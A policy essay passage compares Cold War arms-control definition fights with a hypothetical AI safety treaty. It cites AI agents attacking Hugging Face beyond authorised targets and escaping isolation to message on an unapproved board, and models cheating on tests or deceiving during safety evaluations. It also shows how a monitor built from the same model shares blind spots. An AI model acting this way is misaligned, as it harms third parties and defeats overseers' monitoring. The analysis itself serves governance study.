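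A narrower attribution rule could apply to open-weight models. Companies normally run their models with safeguards, such as filters that block suspicious requests, but someone who downloads a model can run it without them. A treaty might therefore count open-weight models at the rate measured without safeguards, and closed models at the rate measured in ordinary use.

The difference could be large. In a test OpenAI designed after its agents attacked Hugging Face, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards. OpenAI's announcement gives no figure for the model with safeguards, so the size of the discount for closed models is unknown. The rule would mainly affect countries whose companies publish their models, which today would include China. Those countries could answer that outsiders can examine an open model for hidden faults, and that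 this would not count in their favour under a rule about safeguards.

### Existing models and military systems

A government might ask to exempt models already in service when the treaty takes effect, because hospitals and banks would depend on them. The state with more and better models in service would gain most. The exemption could also protect the models that behave worst. In Gray Swan's test, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs and the newer Opus 5.5 in 4.1 per cent. Under a 5 per cent limit with this exemption, Opus 5 could stay in use, while a competitor's new model that cheated half as often could not enter service.

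The states could instead agree to halve their rates from a baseline. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target in the test on which GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time. A baseline set when Sol was the company's best model would allow a rate of 24 per cent, which Astra easily meets, while one set after Astra's release would require a rate of zero. Each government would therefore want the baseline set just before its own models improved, so that the improvement counted towards the required cut.

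A military exemption would be harder to refuse. No army wants to show a rival how its software fails, because the rival could exploit the failures in a war. But an exemption like the one in the EU's AI Act would reward countries for relabelling agents as military. If A transferred 6,000 of its agents to its armed forces, the remaining 4,000 would cause 0.004 expected break-ins an hour. A would then pass the fleet limit of 0.005 without making any agent safer.

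This would burden a state that has little military AI or keeps it apart from its civilian AI. A state whose armed forces and companies share models would benefit, because its officials could decide afterwards whether to label a model civilian or military.

### What a valid proof can leave out

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) says that as proofs become easier to produce, choosing specifications, models and assumptions becomes the hard part. In a treaty, those choices could favour one side even if every proof were valid.

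A's figure of one in a million could itself come from a proof. Suppose each of A's agents has a one-in-1,000 chance per hour of attempting a break-in, and a second AI system that monitors them missed one staged attempt in 1,000. If the world model treats the agents' failures and the monitor's as independent, the chance that an agent attempts a break-in and the monitor misses it is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000 per hour

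Now suppose A built the monitor from the same model as the agents, so it shares their blind spots and misses one in ten of the attempts they actually make. The chance is then one in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher and far above the limit of five in a million. The multiplication is correct in both cases, and a verifier would accept the first certificate because it takes the world model as given, including the assumption of independence.

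A clause that told everyone to assume failures are independent would burden a state that pays for human reviewers or buys its monitors from another developer, because the state would get no credit for the extra expense. The clause has a decent technical excuse, since nobody has good figures for how often such failures occur together and assuming independence keeps the proofs short. But Vaid's experiments are evidence against the assumption. In one, 34 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected, so catching one act did not stop it from encouraging others.

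The scope of a proof can also be one-sided. The proofs Anthropic announced in October 2026 are a good example, partly because their limits are public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 entry points (places where an existing test program feeds data into a library) in 123 software libraries. The proofs show that for inputs under 64 MB, the compiled program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They assume a mathematical model of the Linux operating system and of RISC-V, a family of chip designs.

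The proofs are a large achievement, but their guarantee doesn't cover a 65 MB file or any part of a library that the 239 entry points don't reach. A program that exits normally may still have calculated the wrong answer. These limits aren't faults in the proofs, but if a treaty simply required "a machine-checked proof of memory safety", the proofs could count as evidence about software running in quite different conditions.

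The choice of chip could easily divide two states. If the treaty required all proofs to use the RISC-V model, a state whose data centres ran on x86 chips, the older family found in most servers, would have to replace its hardware or ask for an exception. There is a legitimate technical reason for such a clause, because x86 is notably harder to model (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). But x86 is also much more widely used, and eight days after Anthropic's announcement, Leip announced a machine-checked proof covering a complete x86 program running on Linux. A RISC-V clause could therefore stay in the treaty well after the technical reason for it had disappeared.

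A proof may also leave out a component that the people writing it consider outside their responsibility. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026), a hostile account, describes an encryption library that its maker, Cryspen, had advertised as formally verified. A bug in an internal component made the library give wrong outputs. Symbolic Software argues that the difference between a faulty component and a faulty library doesn't matter to people whose systems were affected. Later that month Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, wrote for Cryspen that developers should say precisely what they verify, against which specification and under which assumptions. A government with something to hide could leave these details vague and put the risky part of a system in a component that the proof doesn't cover.

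Keles (2026) is optimistic about formal verification but complains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things by "formally verified". In a treaty, that phrase alone could cause as much trouble as "heavy bomber" did.

### Where the analogy is weak

Battleships and bombers exist to threaten a rival, whereas an AI accident may well hurt the country that caused it. A country has good reason to want its agents to be safe whatever its rival does, so negotiators might behave more like aviation officials, who all want fewer crashes, than like admirals.

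This is partly true, but Washington and Moscow also shared an interest in avoiding nuclear war, and they still argued about one bomber for more than four years. A common interest makes an agreement worth having, but the states still have to decide who pays for it. Suppose each state's AI agents cause $12 billion of damage a year, $9 billion at home and $3 billion in the other country, and each state could prevent all the damage its own agents cause with a safeguard costing $10 billion a year. Neither state would buy the safeguard alone, because it would pay $10 billion to save itself $9 billion.

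| Who has to install the safeguard | A's yearly gain | B's yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Both | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Only B, because A's present systems already meet the definition | $3 billion | −$1 billion |

Both states gain from a fair agreement, but A gains more from a definition that its existing systems already satisfy. B would refuse that definition if it understood the effect, but it might not realize in time. If all $12 billion of damage fell at home, each state would install the safeguard without a treaty, and A would have no reason to propose a slanted definition. The comparison with arms control therefore gets stronger as more of the harm crosses borders.

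According to Faisal's account of the tracker, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, although all of them were supposed to be isolated. A proof that assumed the isolation would hold could have been valid without covering what the agents did once they were out. In August 2026, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported that agents in a British safety evaluation had taken unauthorised actions online. Nothing about the internet would have confined such actions to one country.

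Harm abroad is also harder to assign to one state than a warship usually was. If a company in B runs an agent built on a model from A, and the agent breaks into a bank in a third country, the break-in could count toward either A's total or B's. Counting by developer would burden the state that exports or publishes models, and counting by operator would burden the state that uses them. If the third country had no agents of its own, it would probably want the strictest limit on offer, much as countries with little arms industry want broad definitions of autonomous weapons.

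The speed of change may be a better reason to doubt the analogy. The naval powers could plan around a cruiser for 20 years, while the winning score in the ARC-AGI-2 competition, an earlier set of puzzles, rose from 24 to 91 per cent in one year. A government that designed a clause to hurt its rival might find that the clause hurt its own companies by the time the treaty took effect. It also couldn't assume that a lead in capability would help it meet a safety limit. CyberScoop reports that AISI found no relation between how capable a model was and how much it cheated. Governments that don't know who will benefit from a rule have more reason to choose a fair one.

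Fast change would make slanted limits and test scores less valuable only if the governments were equally unable to predict how models would score. A government that could examine its companies' unreleased models would have a good idea of how they would score in six months, and its rival would not. Fast change would do much less to discourage slanted exemptions. The advantage from an exemption for military systems doesn't depend on which model is best this year, and neither does the advantage from a rule that counts by developer.

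Governments negotiating an AI safety specification could check draft rules more easily than arms control negotiators could. The CIA had to estimate the Backfire's range from photographs, but a government can download a rival's open models and can often use its closed ones as a customer. It could test those models against every draft clause before agreeing to anything, which would expose many one-sided rules early, at least for public models. The same access would also help a government that wanted to write a one-sided rule, since it could keep adjusting the test until the rival's models failed and its own passed.

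Unlike navies, AI companies also compete for customers with rivals from their own country. The 5 per cent limit on cheating would help OpenAI and Anthropic as much against Google and xAI as against Chinese developers, so an American delegation that proposed it would face complaints at home before it faced any from Beijing.

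## Safeguards against one-sided definitions

Negotiators who cannot agree on a definition sometimes announce their own and hope the other side will respect it. The United States gained almost nothing when it did this in SALT I with the word "heavy".

### The "heavy" missile

The 1972 agreement on offensive weapons, reproduced in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of* (2021), barred the United States and the Soviet Union from converting launchers for light intercontinental missiles into launchers for heavy ones. The Americans mainly feared the SS-9, the largest Soviet missile, but the agreement did not define "heavy". They had wanted to set the limit at 70 cubic metres. According to the Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979), the Soviets answered that both sides already knew what the word meant.

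The line the United States proposed between light and heavy missiles was itself one-sided. The largest light missile in either country was the Soviet SS-11, at 69 cubic metres, so almost any bigger replacement for it would have counted as heavy, while the smaller American missiles could have grown without crossing the line. Sidney Graybeal, who worked on SALT I, said in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) that the Soviets refused the American line because they knew how big their next missile would be.

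The negotiators limited the size of silos instead. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations*, Kissinger accepts Soviet wording under which the size of silos "will not be increased". The final text says "significantly increased", which the delegations took to mean an increase of more than 10 to 15 per cent. In a transcript that the Federation of American Scientists quotes, Brezhnev had told Kissinger on 23 May 1972, "You cannot put large missiles into small holes", and Kissinger replied that it was more complicated than that.

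He was right, partly because the delegations had not said which dimensions could grow. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so its volume depends on its depth and the square of its diameter.

| What grows by 15 per cent | Increase in volume |
|---|---|
| Depth only | 15% |
| Diameter only | 32% |
| Both | 52% |

On the day of signing, the American delegation declared that it would consider a missile heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest existing light missile. Eleven months later the Soviet Union began testing the SS-19. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) puts its volume at about 100 cubic metres, 45 per cent more than the SS-11's. The SS-19 fitted into SS-11 silos that had been only slightly enlarged. The State Department concluded that the Soviet Union had not violated the agreement.

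In June 1972, Kissinger told the press that challenging numbers on which the United States had made its view clear would threaten "the whole basis of this new relationship". When such a challenge came, the United States complained in early 1975 and then referred the question to the SALT II negotiators.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in its *Principal Findings* (1979) on how well the United States could monitor SALT II, wrote that the SS-19 got around protections that Washington believed it had won in SALT I. Graybeal disagreed, saying that the silo rule was meant to keep the SS-9 out of SS-11 silos and that "no one should have dreamed" it would stop the SS-19. The negotiators probably understood the gap better than the senators who had to vote on the agreement.

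A unilateral statement can even help the other side. The 1972 missile defence treaty banned testing air defence radars "in an ABM mode", meaning against ballistic missiles. The United States announced it would not object to radars used for safety or measurement at test ranges. When it later saw a Soviet air defence radar tracking ballistic missiles, the Soviet Union defended itself in terms that closely matched the American exemption. The statement made the American complaint harder to press, even though it did not bind the Soviet Union.

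In AI talks, a government might announce what it considers a "dangerous" model and treat its rival's silence as consent. Graybeal advised never assuming that silence means agreement.

### How SALT II settled the boundary

SALT II defined a heavy missile as one with a greater launch-weight or throw-weight than the heaviest light missile that either side had deployed when the treaty was signed. The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* shows that this missile was the SS-19. The definition let the Soviet Union keep the missile that had caused the dispute, while giving the United States a fixed boundary between light and heavy missiles.

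The treaty also limited growth in a silo's volume to 32 per cent, which is the growth produced by a 15 per cent increase in diameter alone. It measured growth from the silo's "original" volume, meaning its volume in May 1972 or on the day it became operational, whichever was later. Without that baseline, a country could have tripled a silo's volume by enlarging it by 32 per cent four times.

The two sides still had no agreed figure for the SS-19's weight. The United States said its own new light missile would weigh no more than 90,000 kg, with a throw-weight of 3,600 kg, and Moscow said nothing. Senator John Glenn worried that this repeated the mistake of 1972. A CIA official replied that the figures described only the American missile. Glenn's concern was reasonable, but the gap was much smaller than before, because American analysts could compare any new Soviet missile with one they had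 watched for six years.

Negotiators could define a restricted AI model in the same way, as one that scores higher on an agreed set of tests than a named model did at signing. They would then not have to define "dangerous" in the abstract. Both governments would need access to a preserved copy of the named model so that they could retest it when the tests changed. They would probably argue over which model to name, since each would want one at least as capable as its own best.

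### An agreed list of what each side has

In SALT I the United States had to estimate how many launchers the Soviet Union owned. For SALT II the two governments signed a list of their forces as of 1 November 1978.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based missiles | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Launchers for submarine missiles | 656 | 950 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 156 |
| Total | 2,284 | 2,504 |

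With these figures, anyone could work out before ratification how much each side would have to cut. The treaty's first ceiling, 2,400, would have required the Soviet Union to remove 104 launchers or bombers and the United States none. The later ceiling, 2,250, would have required the Soviet Union to remove 254 in total and the United States 34.

The treaty determined what belonged on the list, so weapons the treaty left out, such as the Backfire, were not on it. The list also went out of date quickly. The number of Soviet land-based launchers for multiple-warhead missiles had risen from 576 to 608 by the signing in June 1979, so the treaty required regular updates.

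An AI list could cover data centres, large training runs and the models in service. Data centres would be the easiest to check, because they are large and use a lot of electricity. A list of running agents would be much less reliable, because a company can start many more before an inspector finishes reading it.

### Differences that a rival can see

Some Soviet tanker aircraft were versions of a heavy bomber. SALT II let a country leave such aircraft out of the count if they had "functionally related observable differences", which were visible features showing that they could not do a heavy bomber's job. The lack of bomb bay doors might qualify, but different paint would not. The Soviet Union promised to modify 31 tankers to meet this requirement within six months of the treaty's entry into force.

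The rule sensibly put the work on the owner who wanted the exemption. But the negotiators exempted a Soviet anti-submarine aircraft, the Tu-142, by name without requiring any such differences. The method also depends on the important feature being visible, and a cruise missile's range could not be seen.

AI models are more like cruise missiles than tankers in this respect. Two copies of a model can look identical to an inspector until someone gives one of them different instructions. A useful difference would have to be in the hardware, such as the lack of an outside network connection at a data centre for medical research. Inspectors could confirm that no cable was present, but the owner could install one after they left, so the difference would need continuous monitoring. Rebuilding a tanker as a bomber, by contrast, takes months and happens partly in the open.

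### A private place to complain

The two governments set up the Standing Consultative Commission in December 1972 to deal with doubts about compliance. It met privately in Geneva at least twice a year. By Graybeal's count, the United States raised eight issues about SALT I and the Soviet Union raised five.

Some of these disputes ended well. In 1973 American satellites found new Soviet silos that looked like illegal missile launchers. Moscow said they were launch control posts, and by 1977 American intelligence agreed. The Soviet Union complained about the large shelters that American crews put over missile silos during construction. Washington said the shelters only kept out the weather, but it cut their size by almost half and later stopped using them. In the radar dispute, the Soviet activity stopped soon after the United States raised it.

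Graybeal had been the American commissioner, so he had some reason to praise the commission. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which was less invested in it, also found it valuable, but only when the United States pursued an issue aggressively.

The commission could clear up facts and adjust practices, but it could not make the two governments agree on a boundary. It stopped discussing the SS-19 because the SALT II negotiators were already trying to define "heavy", and Graybeal thought that negotiating in two places might mean giving something up twice for the same concession. The commission also could not force anyone to comply. After the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, Reagan complained in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260* that extensive exchanges in the commission had not corrected Soviet violations. He had already decided to stop basing American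 forces on the SALT limits, according to a summary that the Aerospace Corporation (2021) reproduces.

A similar body for AI could be useful after an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face, when a foreign government would first want to know whether it was a test that went wrong or an attack. The commission would need engineers who could read the agents' logs and some way to confirm that nobody had edited them. It would also have to work much faster, because an AI company might replace a disputed model within two years. The United States took almost that long after the SS-19's first test to raise the issue, partly because analysts needed time to measure the missile.

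### Defining a weapon by its purpose

Graybeal told the senators that definitions must be clear, but that a very specific limit invites the other side to design around it. Nvidia designed its chips for China around such limits. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, avoids much of the problem because it defines chemical weapons by their purpose instead of their formula.

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention counts every toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack. The types and quantities must also be consistent with that purpose. The convention also lists specific chemicals, but the lists mainly determine what governments must declare and open to inspection.

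The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by their intended purpose, so it covers toxic chemicals that are not on its lists. It therefore already banned the Novichok nerve agent used in the 2018 poisoning in Salisbury, England, although member states did not add Novichoks to the lists until November 2019. A treaty that banned only listed chemicals would have missed it. The definition also covers chlorine when someone uses it as a weapon, without banning it from water treatment.

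The Chemical Weapons Convention covers toxic chemicals by default and lets the owner claim a permitted purpose, so an accuser does not have to prove intent. China's proposal to cover only autonomous weapons "designed" to kill people would require that proof. The convention also requires the quantity held to be consistent with the claimed purpose, which outsiders can check. For example, ten tonnes of nerve agent is more than a laboratory needs to test gas masks.

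The permitted purposes, which include law enforcement, can still cause disputes. In 2002, Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. The convention's members argued about such chemicals for years before a majority declared in 2021 that spraying them was inconsistent with law enforcement.

An AI treaty could cover every system able to break into computers unless its owner can show a permitted purpose, such as testing its own defences. This rule would cover a small distilled model that falls below a computing threshold. But the quantity test would be much weaker, because one copy of a model can attack thousands of targets and a defender may have good reason to run thousands of copies. Inspectors would learn more from records of which networks the systems had contacted, though intelligence agencies would probably refuse to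 share those records.

### Trying out a rule before signing it

In a trial application, both sides apply a draft definition to their declared systems and compare the results before signing. This goes further than Hoover's test of the cruiser yardstick in 1929, when American officers applied a formula whose weights the British had not seen.

The nearest precedent is a 1988 experiment in which the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. The two countries had agreed in a 1974 treaty to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but Washington did not trust the available ways of estimating the size of Soviet explosions. The two governments signed new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December. The experiment showed that rivals can test a disputed measurement together without first settling all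 their other disagreements, though it did not compare how much the limit burdened each country.

For AI, both governments would give a joint team the same tests, tools and computing budget, then record how many of each country's declared systems failed each draft clause. If a clause required changes to 5 per cent of one country's systems and 80 per cent of the other's, both governments would know before signing and could not later claim otherwise. The percentages would not be enough to judge whether the clause was fair, because the country with more failures might have more dangerous systems.

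Private test results weaken this safeguard. Suppose states A and B both declare models that break a rule in 10 per cent of runs, and the draft limit is 5 per cent. If A also has an unreleased model that breaks the rule in only 2 per cent of runs, it can comply by releasing that model, while B has to do new work, even though they appear to face the same burden. The states could deposit sealed test results before drafting starts and open them before signing. That would stop them from altering the results later, but not from leaving some out.

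In divide-and-choose, one child cuts a cake and the other picks a piece. For a negotiation, one side would draft two versions of a clause, both acceptable to itself, and the other would pick one. The method works less well for treaties than for cake, because both versions can be bad for the side that chooses.

Suppose each state would walk away from a clause that cost it more than $10 billion a year, and A does the drafting.

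| What A knows | Version | Cost to A | Cost to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little about B's costs | 1 | $6 billion | $9 billion |
| | 2 (B picks this) | $6 billion | $5 billion |
| B's costs, from private tests of B's models | 3 (B picks this) | $1 billion | $9 billion |
| | 4 | $1 billion | $9.5 billion |

When A knows little, it has to be fairly generous or B may reject both versions. Once A has tested B's models, it can offer two versions that B will only just accept.

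A better procedure is for A to write two sets of duties and let B choose one, leaving A with the other. The London Treaty of 1930 did something like this by letting the United States keep its own mix of cruisers or switch to a near copy of Britain's. Private knowledge would still help A, but using it would be risky. Suppose the first set would cost A $12 billion or B $8 billion, and the second would cost A $2 billion or B $9 billion. B should take the first set, leaving A to pay only $2 billion. But if A has slightly overestimated what the second set would cost B, B may take that one instead, leaving A to pay $12 billion.

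### Expiry dates and amendments

An expiry date limits how long a bad definition applies, but it does not remove weapons deployed in the meantime. The SALT I agreement on offensive weapons was to last five years, and its terms were not to prejudice later negotiations. The SALT II Protocol was also temporary. But the Soviet Union deployed the SS-19 while the SALT I agreement was in force, and SALT II then used the SS-19 to define a light missile.

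Short terms also mean more bargaining. The SALT II talks took about six and a half years, roughly as long as the treaty would have lasted from its signing. An AI agreement would need to change faster, since test scores can become useless within a year. But if every definition expired annually, the governments would hardly finish one negotiation before starting the next, and each could hold up the renewal to win unrelated concessions.

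Amendments to SALT II needed the consent of both sides, so whichever side benefited from a flaw could block a correction. The Chemical Weapons Convention is more flexible. Its definition is hard to amend, but technical changes to its lists follow a simpler procedure, and member states can vote if they fail to reach consensus. Voting would not help in a treaty between two rivals, because any disagreement would end in a tie.

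The two governments could keep the main definition permanent and let only specific numbers, such as a score or a computing threshold, expire. They would have to agree in advance on what happens if they miss the deadline for setting new ones. Stalling would benefit the side that disliked the limit if the old number lapsed, and the side that liked the limit if the old number stayed in force indefinitely. Both sides would have less reason to delay if the old number were extended temporarily and an independent technical panel then chose the new one. This could fail if the governments could not agree on who sat on the panel.

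### When openly unequal limits are better

SALT I set unequal limits. Counting land and submarine launchers together, it allowed the Soviet Union about 2,358 and the United States 1,710. The OSD Historical Office, which writes the Pentagon's official history, explains that the higher Soviet ceiling balanced American leads in warheads, multiple-warhead technology and accuracy. The negotiators only had to decide whether they could accept the whole bargain, without agreeing on how many launchers an accurate warhead was worth.

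Stating unequal limits openly is an advantage when two forces differ so much that any formula would need disputed weights. The cruiser negotiators reached the same conclusion in 1930, when they abandoned the yardstick and wrote separate quotas. Open inequality also lets a parliament see what its government has conceded, whereas a formula can hide the concession in a discount for age or a rule about fuel.

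The balance that compensation creates also has to last. The Soviet Union was allowed more missile submarines partly because geography put it at a disadvantage. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, a new Soviet submarine missile then turned out to have a longer range than expected, which reduced that disadvantage. The higher Soviet limit stayed the same. American critics disliked the unequal numbers anyway, and Congress demanded equality in the next treaty.

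Suppose an AI agreement allowed state A 10,000 agents and state B only 3,000, and A promised to sell B advanced chips in return. B would be taking a considerable risk, because A could stop the sales in a week, much as the United States suddenly required a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China. The agreement should therefore release B from its lower limit if the chips stop arriving. Japan had a safer arrangement in 1922, when it accepted fewer battleships in return for a freeze on fortifying Pacific bases. It was safer because both promises were in the same treaty and new fortifications are much easier to notice than a delayed shipment of chips.
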